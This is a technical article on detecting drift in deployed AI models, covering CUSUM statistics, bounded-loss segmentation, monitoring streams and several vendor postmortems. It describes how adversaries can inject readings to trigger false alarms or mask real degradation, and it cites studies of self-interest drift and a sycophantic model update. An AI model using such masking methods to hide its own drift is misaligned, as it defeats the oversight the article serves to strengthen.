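# Monitoring deployed AI systems for drift with bounded-loss changepoint detection under adversarial outliers

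## Changepoint monitoring and the problem of extreme readings

Changepoint detection is the branch of statistics concerned with finding the times at which a sequence of measurements changes its behaviour. Its early applications were in industrial quality control, where an inspector measures items as they leave a production line and must decide when the machine has gone out of adjustment. Seismologists now use the same methods, as do people who monitor internet traffic, power networks and, more recently, AI models after release.

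A company that runs a model for the public cannot inspect its behaviour as a whole, so it has to summarise that behaviour in numbers, such as an hourly score on a fixed set of test questions or the average length of the responses in a batch. Each number is a reading, and the readings in order of arrival form a stream. While the model works as intended, the readings scatter around a typical level, and the company can keep a stretch of them as a baseline for comparison with later ones. A changepoint is a time at which the typical level shifts and stays shifted. The readings between two successive changepoints form a segment.

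Deployed models can undergo lasting shifts that start small. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes a routing error that began on August 5, 2025, and sent about 0.8% of the requests for one of the company's Claude models to servers meant for much longer inputs, which degraded the responses. A routine load-balancing change on August 29 increased the affected share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, and the first fix went out on September 4. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes similar problems in spring 2026, caused by three separate changes to its coding product. One was a bug that, from March 26 to April 10, kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning in any session that had once been idle for an hour. In both years, staff at first found it hard to distinguish the complaints from normal variation in user feedback, and in 2026 the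 company's own evaluations did not initially reproduce the faults.

A spike is a single reading that lands far from the rest, after which readings return to their previous level, and nothing about the model has changed. It can occur when one user asks for a dozen very long documents, or when a scoring script crashes and returns a zero. An outlier is any reading that does not come from the model's ordinary behaviour, and spikes are the extreme, isolated kind. Korycki and Krawczyk (2020), in *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, use the word "blips" for such singular random changes, which a detector should ignore.

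### The alarm as a stopping time

Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, sets out the case for treating the supervision of language models as a changepoint problem. Each completed interaction, consisting of a prompt, a response and whatever feedback follows, yields a monitored score Zₜ. From the scores so far the operator computes a detection statistic Wₜ, and the alarm goes off at the time

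τ = inf{t ≥ 1 : Wₜ(Z₁, …, Zₜ) > b},

that is, at the first reading for which the statistic exceeds a threshold b. Statisticians call τ a stopping time, because the decision to stop at reading t may depend only on readings up to t. The operator sets b so as to control false alarms while the system stays in its reference state.

According to Xie, the level can move because of changes in the prompts, the user population, the retrieval corpora (the document collections a system searches), the tool environment, the user feedback loop or the refusal policy, as well as model updates and adversarial use. Xie argues that the effects of such changes are better viewed as "regime changes" than as isolated errors, and that an alarm might trigger recalibration, a fallback system, an audit, human review or the suspension of a feature. The article is a position piece with no experiments. Xie treats adversarial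 use as one cause of drift and does not consider users who try to manipulate the detector.

A good alarm rule has a long average run length and a short detection delay. The average run length is the expected number of readings before a false alarm when nothing has changed; its reciprocal is the false-alarm rate. The detection delay is the number of readings between a real change and the alarm. Raising the threshold makes false alarms rarer but lengthens the delay. Xie, Zou and colleagues illustrate this in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) with a simulated stream whose level rises by a tenth of a standard deviation after 500 readings, too little to see by eye. With a threshold of 2, their detector raised the alarm 60 readings after the change. A threshold of 1 would have detected the change sooner, but it produced a false alarm at reading 112.

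A fixed threshold is enough to control the average run length, but some operators may prefer a stricter guarantee that the probability of ever raising a false alarm is small, however long the monitor runs. *Fast Online Changepoint Detection via Functional Pruning CUSUM Statistics* (Romano, Eckley and colleagues, 2021) explains that this guarantee requires a threshold that rises as readings accumulate.

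### Page's CUSUM, by hand

The standard statistic dates from 1954, when E. S. Page proposed what became known as the CUSUM, for "cumulative sum". Suppose that ordinary readings follow a bell curve, rescaled so that the baseline level is 0 and the standard deviation is 1, and that the operator wants to catch a rise to a level μ₁. Starting from W₀ = 0, the recursion is

Wₙ = max{0, Wₙ₋₁ + μ₁(xₙ − μ₁/2)}.

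The term added at each step is half of xₙ² − (xₙ − μ₁)², the reading's squared distance from the old level minus its squared distance from the new one. It is positive when the reading is closer to the new level, so the sum tends to fall before a change and rise after it. Taking the maximum with zero keeps the sum from becoming very negative over months of normal readings, which would delay the detection of a real change.

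Suppose a monitor tracks batch averages of response length, which have a baseline of 400 words and a standard deviation of 20, and is set to detect a rise of one standard deviation. Then μ₁ = 1, and each reading adds its standardised value minus one half to the running sum. The threshold is 5. In the first invented stream below, the typical length rises by about 30 words after reading 4 and stays there. The second stream has the same first four readings, then one batch averaging 520 words, then ordinary batches.

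| Reading | Words, lasting shift | CUSUM | Words, one spike | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 406 | 0 | 406 | 0 |
| 2 | 384 | 0 | 384 | 0 |
| 3 | 418 | 0.4 | 418 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 396 | 0 | 396 | 0 |
| 5 | 436 | 1.3 | 520 | 5.5 (alarm) |
| 6 | 418 | 1.7 | 402 | 5.1 |
| 7 | 444 | 3.4 | 388 | 4.0 |
| 8 | 426 | 4.2 | 408 | 3.9 |
| 9 | 422 | 4.8 | 394 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 440 | 6.3 (alarm) | 404 | 2.8 |

Under the lasting shift, the readings together push the sum over the threshold at reading 10, a delay of six, though none is remarkable by itself (the largest is 2.2 standard deviations above the baseline). The spike is a single reading six standard deviations above the baseline, which adds 5.5 to the sum and sets off the alarm by itself. If the operator doesn't reset the sum, it is still at 2.8 five readings later, so a second, much smaller spike would be enough to set off another alarm.

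Under the normal distribution that the recursion assumes, a reading more than 5.5 standard deviations above the baseline occurs about once in fifty million readings. In a real stream of response lengths, one reading in a hundred may be that large, in which case the average run length cannot exceed about a hundred readings, whatever the design calculation predicted. Raising the threshold works poorly because it slows detection. The threshold would have to be about 19.5 to prevent a single reading of 20 standard deviations from triggering an alarm. A real shift of one standard deviation adds only half a unit per reading on average, so it would then take about 39 readings to detect.

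Searching over shift sizes makes the detector even more sensitive to extreme readings. Page's recursion needs a value for μ₁, and Romano and colleagues point out that it has almost no power against changes less than half the assumed size, because the sum then drifts downwards even after the change. Their algorithm runs the recursion for every possible μ₁ at once, but a single reading x can then contribute as much as x²/2, which for the 520-word batch is 18 instead of 5.5. They therefore also offer a version for streams with outliers that uses the biweight loss, which equals squared error up to a cut-off and stays constant beyond it.

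### How long a real change takes to show

For a CUSUM whose assumptions hold, theory gives a simple rule for the delay. Xie and colleagues state it in general form: the delay is roughly the logarithm of the average run length, divided by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distributions after and before the change. That divergence measures how much evidence of the change one reading carries on average. For bell-curve readings with standard deviation σ and a shift of size κ it equals κ²/(2σ²), so that

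delay ≈ 2σ² ln(average run length) / κ².

As in the table, a threshold of about ln(average run length) keeps false alarms as rare as required. After the change, the sum climbs by κ²/(2σ²) per reading until it reaches the threshold.

Shift size matters most because detection time is inversely proportional to its square, so a shift half as large takes four times as long to detect. Anthropic's routing error affected 0.8% of requests at first and 16% at the end of August. If every misrouted request lost the same amount of quality, the average score shifted twenty times as much at 16% as at 0.8%, and with equal noise the first stage would take four hundred times as long to detect. A quality monitor could easily have missed the error in the early weeks and caught it at the end of August.

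Less noise shortens the delay. Averaging four responses into each reading cuts both σ² and the delay in readings to a quarter, but each reading then takes four responses, so about the same number of users meet the fault before the alarm. The average run length can be made much longer with a comparatively small increase in delay. For a shift of one standard deviation, going from one false alarm in a thousand readings to one in a million raises the delay from about 14 readings to about 28.

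The rule is an approximation that improves as the average run length grows, and it is close enough for planning with the chart used above (μ₁ = 1, threshold 5). *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter on quality control, gives computed values for this chart when it is set to detect both rises and falls, with an average run length of 465. Detecting a shift of one standard deviation takes 10.4 readings on average, compared with the rule's estimate of 12.3. Detecting a shift of two standard deviations takes 4.0, compared with an estimate of 3.1.

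Among detectors with the same average run length, the CUSUM has the shortest detection delay after the least favourable run of earlier readings. Gary Lorden showed in 1971 that this holds in the limit of rare false alarms, and George Moustakides proved in 1986 that it holds exactly. These theorems assume that the operator knows the distribution of the readings before and after the change, and that successive readings are independent. Autocorrelation, the dependence of a reading on those shortly before it, violates the second assumption. Outliers violate the first, and Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Online change point detection under heavy-tailedness and contamination*, observe that cumulative-sum methods built for well-behaved noise often fail when outliers or heavy tails are present.

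### Offline and online detection

The discussion so far has covered online detection, in which readings arrive one at a time and the operator must decide after each whether to act. Offline detection, or segmentation, uses a complete record to estimate how many changepoints it contains and where they are. A common method is to choose the division into segments that minimises total misfit plus a fixed penalty for each changepoint. Detection delay does not apply offline, so methods are judged instead on how accurately they locate the changepoints.

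An analyst who sees all ten readings of the second stream can tell that the 520-word batch is a spike, because the five readings after it sit at the old level. At reading 5, the online monitor has not seen those later readings. A spike can have the same value as the first reading after a very large shift, and only later readings can distinguish the two. Any online detector that tolerates spikes must therefore wait for some of those readings, which delays detection, especially of large changes that a plain CUSUM would catch at once.

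### An adversary's two aims

Some outliers are deliberate. Anyone who can send requests to a public model can influence some of the readings. Li and Yu's *Adversarially robust change point detection* (2021) simulates two ways an attacker might do this. In one, the true level stays constant and the injected readings create spurious changepoints. In the other, called masking, the true level moves, and the injected readings hide each change by offsetting it so that the average of the observed stream stays flat.

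False alarms create work for the operator. If an alarm leads to a rollback or the suspension of a feature, an adversary who can raise alarms at will can take a healthy system out of service. Korycki and Krawczyk describe how classifiers that retrain themselves whenever a detector reports drift spend computing time adapting to false data and become less accurate. After a dozen needless rollbacks, an operator is likely to raise the threshold or stop reading the alerts. Both delay the response to a real change, so a campaign of false alarms can have the same effect as masking.

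Masking hides a real change from the operator, so a degraded or unsafe model stays in service while the monitor shows a normal level. In Korycki and Krawczyk's setting, poisoned data that contradict a real drift slow the system's adaptation, and enough of them can nullify it. If the detector relies on plain averages, an adversary who controls a tenth of the readings can cancel a rise of size κ by placing those readings 9κ below the baseline, since nine readings at κ and one at −9κ average to zero.

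In their simple forms, both attacks, false alarms and masking, depend on readings far from the ordinary range, and a bounded loss limits how much any such reading can contribute. This removes the easiest way to cause a false alarm, which is to send a single extreme reading. It is much less clear what happens when the adversary sends many moderately unusual readings, or when a real change is so large that the new readings look like outliers. Anyone building such a monitor needs to know which of the two attacks a bounded loss protects against, and under what assumptions about the adversary and the stream.

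## Choosing what to measure and who can influence it

To cause false alarms or mask drift, an attacker must be able to change the monitor's readings. The choice of stream therefore determines who can attack, before the operator picks a threshold or a loss function. It also determines which faults can show up in the readings. The table compares seven candidate streams for a company that monitors its own model.

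| Stream | Who can inject readings | Range of values | Drift it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private test prompts on a schedule | Staff, or anyone who learns the prompts | Pass or fail | Faults in parts of the product the tests do not use |
| Scores on live traffic | Any user | Fixed by the scoring scale | Changes the scoring model cannot recognise |
| User feedback | Any user, or a campaign | Single votes bounded, number of complaints unbounded | Changes users like, and faults in unattended automated jobs |
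| Log-probabilities on a private prompt | Staff | At most zero, no lower limit | Changes that appear only later in a response |
| Response length | Any user | From zero to the output limit | Worse answers of the same length |
| Latency | Any user who can load the servers | From zero to the time-out | Worse answers at the same speed |
| Tool calls by an agent | Any user, or the owner of a connected tool | Shares bounded, counts limited only by session length | Bad reasoning behind a normal pattern of calls |

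An outside auditor who tests a company's model through its API (the interface other programs use to send it requests) must add the provider to every row, because the provider could recognise the auditor's prompts and answer them from an unchanged copy of the model.

### Two episodes that evaluations missed

The Claude routing error of August 2025 was one of three overlapping faults. On August 25 Anthropic misconfigured some servers, which caused its models to occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. A code change deployed the same day exposed a compiler bug that sometimes removed the most probable next token (a word or part of a word) from consideration. Anthropic says in its postmortem that its evaluations missed the degradation, partly because the model often recovers well from isolated mistakes. The company also says it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations.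 Complaints jumped on August 29, but staff did not connect them with that day's load-balancing change. Privacy controls also limited engineers' access to the affected conversations.

In a case like this, detection depends heavily on where a company sends its test prompts. The misrouted share reached 16% on Anthropic's own service but peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's Bedrock platform. It stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI, where a monitor would have had practically no chance of detecting the fault. Routing was also "sticky", so follow-up messages tended to return to the same wrong server. A monitor that reused one long conversation would probably have kept testing the same server, whether healthy or faulty.

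Even well-placed test prompts would rarely have hit the fault early on. One prompt an hour, each in a new conversation, would have reached a wrong server about once in five days while the misrouted share was 0.8%, and about four times a day at the peak rate. The early stage of the fault would have looked like occasional bad readings, which a spike-tolerant detector ignores.

The faults of March and April 2026 were in the software around the model. On March 4 Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort in Claude Code, its coding product, from high to medium, and it reversed this on April 7 after users objected. The bug that discarded earlier reasoning followed on March 26. On April 16 the company added an instruction limiting text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 words, and it withdrew the instruction on April 20. According to Anthropic, none of this affected the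 API, so test prompts sent directly to the API would have produced normal scores throughout.

The reasoning bug got past human and automated code review, unit tests and end-to-end tests. Two unrelated experiments made the bug harder for staff to reproduce. The length instruction had shown no regression in several weeks of internal testing. Staff later removed prompt lines one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop.

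Anthropic credits users who sent in reports or posted reproducible examples with helping it find the problems. By then, Fortune (2026) was reporting that users had cancelled subscriptions and that a senior AI executive at the chip company AMD had called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks". After the 2025 episode, Anthropic had committed to running quality evaluations continuously on production systems, but the reasoning bug appeared only in sessions that had sat idle, and the effect of the length instruction appeared only in a wider test suite.

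### How many test runs a small drop takes

Results from private test prompts are passes or fails, so no single reading can be extreme and a bounded loss adds little. The difficulty is noise. Suppose the pass rate falls from 80% to 77%, roughly the size of drop that Anthropic eventually measured. One result has a variance of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 and the shift is 0.03, so with an average run length of 10,000 the CUSUM delay rule gives

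delay ≈ 2 × 0.16 × ln(10,000) / 0.03² ≈ 3,300 test runs.

At 100 questions a day, detecting the length instruction would have taken 33 days. The instruction was live for four days, and catching it in that time would have required more than 800 questions a day. If misrouted requests had passed 60% of the time instead of 80%, detecting the routing error would have taken about 2,900 runs at its peak, when the overall pass rate fell by 3.2 points, and over a million in its first weeks, when it fell by 0.16 points.

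Comparing two versions of a model question by question can reduce these numbers. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, count only the flips, the questions that one version passes and the other fails. If the new version is no worse, a flip is equally likely to go either way, so a binomial test can detect whether too many went from pass to fail. With this test they could attribute accuracy drops as small as 0.3% to real degradation. At typical values (50% accuracy, with 10% of questions flipping), ignoring the pairing overstates the standard error by a factor of about 2.2.

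A monitor can apply this idea by subtracting each question's average baseline pass rate from its results. If an unchanged model flips on 10% of questions between runs, the subtraction lowers the variance from 0.16 to 0.05 and the delay from about 3,300 runs to about 1,000. Kübler and colleagues also recommend dropping questions that are unlikely to flip, because they add cost but no signal. They were able to shrink one benchmark by almost half and keep most of the flips. If the dropped half never flips, the delay halves again, to about 500 runs. The risk is losing coverage, because a future fault may affect questions that are stable under small numerical changes.

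Scores on scheduled tests can also drift when the model has not changed. In agentic coding tests, the model writes and runs programs in an environment with limited memory, processing power and time. Anthropic notes in an article on such tests that two agents with different resource budgets "aren't taking the same test". Moving the tests to other machines can therefore create a changepoint in the scores.

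### One token's probabilities

A much cheaper signal is the probability a model assigns to each possible next token before it writes anything. Some APIs return the logarithms of the largest of these probabilities. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send the prompt "x", request a single token of output and record the log-probabilities. These values fluctuate even when the model hasn't changed, because they also depend on the hardware and on other users' requests in the same batch. The method therefore averages each token's log-probability over several requests, before and after a possible change, and takes the mean absolute difference between the two sets of averages. It then shuffles the requests between the two groups many times to estimate how often chance alone would produce a difference that large.

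To measure accuracy, the researchers made 290 altered versions of five open models by fine-tuning them, deleting weights or adding noise. They scored each method by its AUC, the probability that an altered model gets a higher test statistic than an unaltered one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Costs are for hourly sampling at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices.

| Method | Output per round of sampling | AUC | Cost per year |
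|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | One token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions from the MMLU benchmark | Answers to 100 multiple-choice questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 50-token responses to 25 prompts | 0.670 | $146 |

Log-probability tracking may be only slightly more accurate overall than the algebra questions, since their 95% intervals overlap, but it is more than two thousand times cheaper. It also detected much smaller changes of some kinds. For example, it detected the deletion of one weight in a thousand, while the algebra questions detected deletion only when about one weight in sixteen was removed.

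Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 endpoints (models as served by particular providers) every hour for more than four months. They compared adjacent windows of 24 readings and flagged a change when the difference exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, and 34 of the changes were in open-weight models. Nobody outside the providers knows how many were real, so the study gives no false-alarm rate for live use. The researchers name four providers that were asked about earlier suspected changes, of which two did not reply and two declined to share details.

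Outsiders can hardly attack this stream, since their traffic adds noise but doesn't let them control the values. The provider can attack it by recognising the prompt or storing old answers. Outside auditors often can't get the data, because only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log-probabilities. A single first token also doesn't show whether a change is harmful. A fresh one-letter prompt could not have revealed the Claude Code bug, which occurred only in sessions with a history.

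### Prompts on the border between two answers

Where an API returns only text, the choice of prompt can make up for much of the lost information. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, use "border inputs", prompts for which two or more tokens tie as the most probable next token. Their analysis gives the detectability of a small change in the model's parameters as

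SNR² = (1/τ²) · hᵀ Jᵀ Σ J h.

Here h is the direction of the change, J describes how the token scores respond to the parameters, and Σ is the covariance of the sampled token. The temperature τ controls how random the sampling is. When one token is clearly ahead, lowering τ makes the output constant, so Σ shrinks to zero faster than τ² and the change becomes undetectable. When two tokens tie, Σ does not shrink, and detectability grows without limit as τ falls. A tiny change then breaks the tie, and a prompt that used to give two answers starts giving one.

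Finding such prompts doesn't require access to the model's internals. The method sends short random prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keeps those that produce different outputs. It then tracks five of them, comparing three new samples of each with 50 stored ones. On altered versions of nine open models, this reached an AUC of 0.9 at $2.20 a year. The best rival that also used only text reached 0.61 at that price and needed $67 a year to reach 0.88.

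Researchers searched 131 commercial endpoints and found border inputs on 78% of them. In a separate trial, they monitored 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight changes, one of which matches a model replacement in the provider's public changelog. Their statistic lies between 0 and 1, and they counted a change only if it stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above 0.5 for at least four more. This rule filters out isolated spikes but delays detection by four days.

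Both methods are designed to detect changes whatever the cause. A server software update can trigger the same alarm as a tampered model, so an alarm is best treated as a reason to run slower, more informative tests.

### A calibrated test of dispositions

For safety, the most important change to detect is the model becoming more willing to do harm. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, measures a model's dispositions, which are stable tendencies such as refusing dangerous requests or accepting being shut down. One set of questions tests self-interest and another tests acceptance of oversight, each with 30 questions in six paraphrases. A third set uses 35 harmful requests from a public benchmark. A separate language model labels every reply as aligned or not.

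Kaplan first checked how much the measurements differ when nothing has changed. Each of 40 model configurations answered all the questions twice, so the true difference between the two rounds was zero. On self-interest, the measured difference was typically about 3 percentage points in either direction and averaged 0.6. The 95% interval excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, as chance would predict. Most of the noise came from the tested models and little from the labelling, so adding questions improves precision more than using a better labeller does. Halving the smallest detectable drift takes four times as many questions.

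With 30 questions, the instrument could detect a shift in self-interest of about 3 points in a model that started near the top of the scale, and of 6.5 to 11 points in models whose answers varied more. These figures apply to one before-and-after comparison at the 5% level. An operator who repeated the comparison every day would get a false alarm about every 20 days, so a continuous monitor needs a stricter threshold and will detect only larger shifts.

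Kaplan then fine-tuned two small open models on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. In a preliminary run over seven dispositions, the overall score fell by 2.6 points, which was within the noise, but self-interest alone worsened by about 18 points. A monitor that averages all its safety questions into one score could miss such a change. When 75% of the training data was harmful, one model was 1 point less aligned on self-interest than a version trained on correct advice if it reasoned before answering, and 30 points less aligned if it didn't. A company that offers both settings therefore needs a separate stream of measurements for each.

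Readings of an unmodified model differed by up to 3 points between server instances, as much as the smallest drift the instrument can detect. The questions were also easy to recognise as tests, with an average rating of 6 out of 7 for test resemblance. Readings on the most test-like questions did not drift less than readings on the others, but the study did not include a model that deliberately conceals drift.

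### Streams that users can write to

Monitoring real conversations captures the idle sessions, long documents and odd combinations of tools that a test set leaves out. But it also gives every user some influence over the measurements, and a change in who uses the product can look like a change in the model.

User feedback exposed both Anthropic episodes, but it can also mislead. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update on April 25, 2025, that made ChatGPT flatter users and validate their doubts and anger. Offline evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update before launch seemed to like it, though some expert testers had said that the behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after its release. A monitor that raised an alarm only when approval fell would have missed the change. The update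 also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes as a training signal, and where a company does that, people who inject votes can influence the model as well as the monitor.

Tibo (2025), in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, describes how the team behind Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, investigated a rise in public complaints that autumn. The team found no single major cause, only shifts in behaviour and several smaller problems, including a bug that made the model switch language mid-answer in under 0.25% of sessions. Users had complained of slow tasks while the team's latency figures were improving. In some of these sessions the model was retrying tasks with longer and longer time-outs, so time per task would have been a more useful measure than time per request. The team also linked each feedback report to the hardware that had served the conversation, so it could look for a fault on one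 group of machines.

Response length and tool calls are easy to record and can reveal changes in behaviour that nobody has written a test for. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes an outside audit by Stella Laurenzo of 6,852 Claude Code sessions containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that the model had shifted from researching code before changing it towards editing straight away. Monitoring response length would probably have detected the effect of the April 16 instruction within a few batches. But Anthropic wanted shorter responses, so staff could easily have dismissed the alarm as confirmation that the instruction worked.

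### Batching and its price under attack

Operators often average many responses into one reading. Averaging 50 reduces the standard deviation by a factor of about seven and brings the readings closer to the bell curve that CUSUM assumes. It also increases the share of readings that contain corrupted data. If 1% of responses are corrupted at random, about 39% of batches of 50 contain at least one corrupted response (1 − 0.99⁵⁰), as do about 87% of batches of 200. An adversary who can time the injections needs to corrupt only 2% of responses to reach every batch of 50.

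This matters more when the raw values can vary widely. The 520-word batch that set off the CUSUM alarm in the earlier example could consist of 49 responses of 400 words and one of 6,400. If the operator caps each length at 1,000 words before averaging, the same long response raises the average by only 12 words, about half a standard deviation. With pass/fail results, one wrong entry in a batch of 50 moves the average by two percentage points, about a third of a standard deviation.

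Limits on individual values should be applied before averaging. A bounded loss applied afterward can limit the influence of a bad batch, but it also discards the information in the batch's 49 good responses, and it leaves a detector designed for rare outliers with 39% of its readings corrupted.

### A procedure for choosing two streams

1. Write a private set of test questions and keep it out of public benchmarks. Send the questions through the same public build and routing that customers use, in new sessions, and include some sessions that have sat idle for over an hour.
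2. Keep the test environment and the scoring model fixed. Run separate streams for each disposition of concern, and for reasoning on and off.
3. Run the whole set at least twice on the unchanged model to measure the noise, then use the delay rule to work out how many questions a day the smallest important drop requires. If log-probabilities are available, add them as a cheap hourly check.
4. For the second stream, score a random sample of live conversations on a fixed scale. Limit how many readings one account can contribute to a batch, limit extreme values before averaging, and record the hardware and product version behind each reading.
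5. Let an alarm on the private stream trigger a rollback if necessary. An alarm on the live stream should trigger an investigation and an immediate extra run of the private tests, so that users who inject readings cannot take a healthy model out of service by themselves.

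## How a bounded loss limits the effect of one extreme reading

The 520-word batch in the first section set off the CUSUM alarm because squared error has no upper limit. *Changepoint Detection in the Presence of Outliers* (Fearnhead and Rigaill, 2016) replaces squared error with a loss that stops growing at a fixed distance. The method compares ways of dividing the stream into segments and picks the one with the lowest penalized loss.

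### The penalised cost and four losses

Write the readings as y₁, …, yₙ. A loss function γ(y; θ) measures the misfit between a reading y and a level θ. The cost of a segment is the total loss of its readings, calculated at whichever level makes that total smallest:

C(yₛ, …, yₜ) = min over θ of [γ(yₛ; θ) + … + γ(yₜ; θ)].

The cost of a segmentation is the sum of C + β over its segments, where β is the penalty. Every segmentation includes at least one β, and each changepoint adds another. Without the penalty, putting every reading in its own segment would minimize the cost, at zero.

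Let r = |y − θ| be the distance between a reading and the level. Fearnhead and Rigaill consider four main losses:

- squared error: r²
- absolute error: r
- Huber loss: r² if r < K, and 2Kr − K² otherwise
- biweight loss: r² if r < K, and K² otherwise

The Huber loss follows squared error up to the cut-off K and then increases linearly without limit. The biweight loss also follows squared error up to K, but then stays flat at K². A tilted version of absolute error, which also has no upper limit, can detect changes in a quantile instead of the centre. This might suit an operator who cares about the slowest tenth of responses.

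The table gives the loss from one reading at three distances, for K = 3 and ordinary noise with a standard deviation of 1. The last column assumes a penalty of 13.8 and a spike in the middle of a long segment.

| Loss | Cost at distance 2 | At distance 10 | At distance 50 | Distance beyond which the spike gets its own segment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 4 | 100 | 2,500 | 5.3 |
| Absolute error | 2 | 10 | 50 | 27.6 |
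| Huber | 4 | 51 | 291 | 6.1 |
| Biweight | 4 | 9 | 9 | None |

An operator would normally scale the penalty to suit the loss, which would change the numbers in the last column, but the first three would still be finite.

### Why an unbounded loss isolates a spike

Fearnhead and Rigaill's Theorem 2.1 covers any loss that increases with distance and has no upper limit. With such a loss, if all the other readings are fixed and one is extreme enough, the optimal segmentation puts a changepoint on each side of it.

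Suppose the loss is unbounded and a segmentation puts the extreme reading yₜ in the same segment as its neighbour yₜ₊₁. Whatever the segment's level, it must lie at least half the gap between the two readings away from one of them. The segment's total loss is therefore at least the loss at distance |yₜ − yₜ₊₁|/2, which grows without limit as yₜ moves away from yₜ₊₁.

Placing a changepoint on each side of yₜ adds at most 2β in penalties. The reading then has zero loss, because it is alone in its segment and the segment's level can equal yₜ. The loss from the other readings no longer depends on yₜ. If the loss function is unbounded, the saving exceeds 2β once yₜ is far enough from the neighbouring readings, and the spike then gets its own segment.

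The Huber loss, a standard tool of robust statistics, reduces the influence of a spike. In this method, though, it only changes how large a single reading must be to create two false changepoints. An attacker who can make a reading as large as they like can still create them.

### Why a bounded loss requires a minimum segment length

With the biweight loss, no reading can cost more than K², so isolating one can never save more than K². Theorem 2.2 extends this to several readings. Every segment in the cheapest segmentation must contain more than β/K² readings, a number known as the minimum segment length. (Fearnhead and Rigaill state the theorem with K standing for the cap itself, so their formula reads β/K.)

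The proof compares keeping a short segment of m readings with merging it into a neighbouring segment. Merging removes the changepoint between the two segments and gives all m readings the neighbour's level. The loss on the neighbour's own readings stays the same, the loss on the m readings is at most K² each, and the total penalty falls by β. If mK² is less than β, merging lowers the penalised loss, so the original segmentation did not minimise it.

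A temporary departure from the baseline has to last longer to be detected. If the level moves away and then returns to its old value, the segments on both sides share a level, so merging the departure into them removes two changepoints. By the same argument, the departure must contain more than 2β/K² readings.

The method resists a single spike anywhere in the stream only if the minimum segment length is at least 1, so the cap must not exceed the penalty. With a penalty of 13.8, K can be at most about 3.7 standard deviations. At K = 4 the cap is 16, and one spike at the end of the stream is enough to produce a changepoint.

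This protection also hides short real changes. If a fault lasts for fewer readings than the minimum, the method treats its readings as outliers, however bad they are. Fearnhead and Rigaill therefore advise choosing K and β so that the minimum is shorter than any segment the user wants to detect. They also warn that the method can miss segments only slightly longer than the minimum.

### Counting spikes

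Suppose the stream has 1,000 readings, the noise has a standard deviation of 1, K is 3 and the penalty is β = 2 ln 1000, about 13.8. The cap is then 9 and the minimum segment length is about 1.5. For simplicity, let every ordinary reading equal the baseline of 0. On the response-length monitor, one unit is 20 words, so a reading of 50 is a batch that averages 1,400 words instead of 400.

One spike of 50 in mid-stream adds 9 to the total loss if it stays in its segment. Isolating it would take two changepoints, which add a penalty of 27.6, so the method leaves it where it is. A spike of 5,000 would also add 9. Under squared error, the spike of 50 would add 2,500, and even the 520-word batch, at six standard deviations, would add 36. Both exceed 27.6, so each would get its own segment.

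A spike at the end of the stream is easier to isolate because it needs only one changepoint. A single spike still adds only 9 to the total loss, less than the 13.8 penalty for a changepoint. Two consecutive spikes of 50 add 18 if the segment stays at the old level. A new segment at level 50 fits both exactly and adds only the 13.8 penalty, so the method reports a change.

If the last two readings are 50 and 80, the detector does not report a change. Their combined loss at the old level is 18, but a new segment can match only one of them. The other is more than three units from the new level and adds 9 to the loss, which brings the total for the new segment to 22.8. Under this bounded loss, two spikes trigger a change only if they lie within about 2.9 units of each other.

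In the middle of the stream, three equal spikes add 27 to the loss, just under the penalty of 27.6 for two changepoints, so they don't produce a separate segment. Four spikes add 36, which is enough to produce one. In their simulations, Fearnhead and Rigaill multiply the penalty by a factor that is about 0.97 for this cut-off. This lowers the penalty for two changepoints to 26.8, so three equal spikes would also be enough.

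The same count applies to a genuine change. If the level really did jump to 50, the method would not report the change until the second reading.

### Finding the cheapest segmentation

A stream of n readings has 2ⁿ⁻¹ possible segmentations, a 301-digit number when n is 1,000. Fearnhead and Rigaill find the lowest-cost segmentation exactly with an algorithm called R-FPOP (robust functional pruning optimal partitioning). It processes the readings in order and, after reading t, stores a curve, Qₜ(θ), which gives the lowest possible cost of the first t readings if the current segment has level θ. The curve's minimum, Qₜ, is the cost of the best segmentation of those t readings.

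The update rule is

Qₜ(θ) = min{Qₜ₋₁(θ), Qₜ₋₁ + β} + γ(yₜ; θ).

The first term in the braces is the cost of continuing the current segment at level θ. The second is the cost of taking the best segmentation of the earlier readings and starting a new segment. Whichever is cheaper, the new reading then adds its loss. With the biweight loss, every curve consists of pieces that are either parabolas or flat lines, so the computer has to store only a list of intervals with a formula for each. One update has five steps:

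1. Find the lowest point of the old curve, Qₜ₋₁.
2. Compare the old curve with a flat line at height Qₜ₋₁ + β. Where the curve is above the line, replace it with the line and record t − 1 as the most recent changepoint for those levels. This can split an interval into two or three.
3. Merge neighbouring intervals that both lie on the flat line.
4. Add the loss of the new reading. This splits intervals again at yₜ − K and yₜ + K, where the biweight loss changes from a parabola to a flat line.
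5. Find the lowest point of the new curve, and store its height and the changepoint recorded for it.

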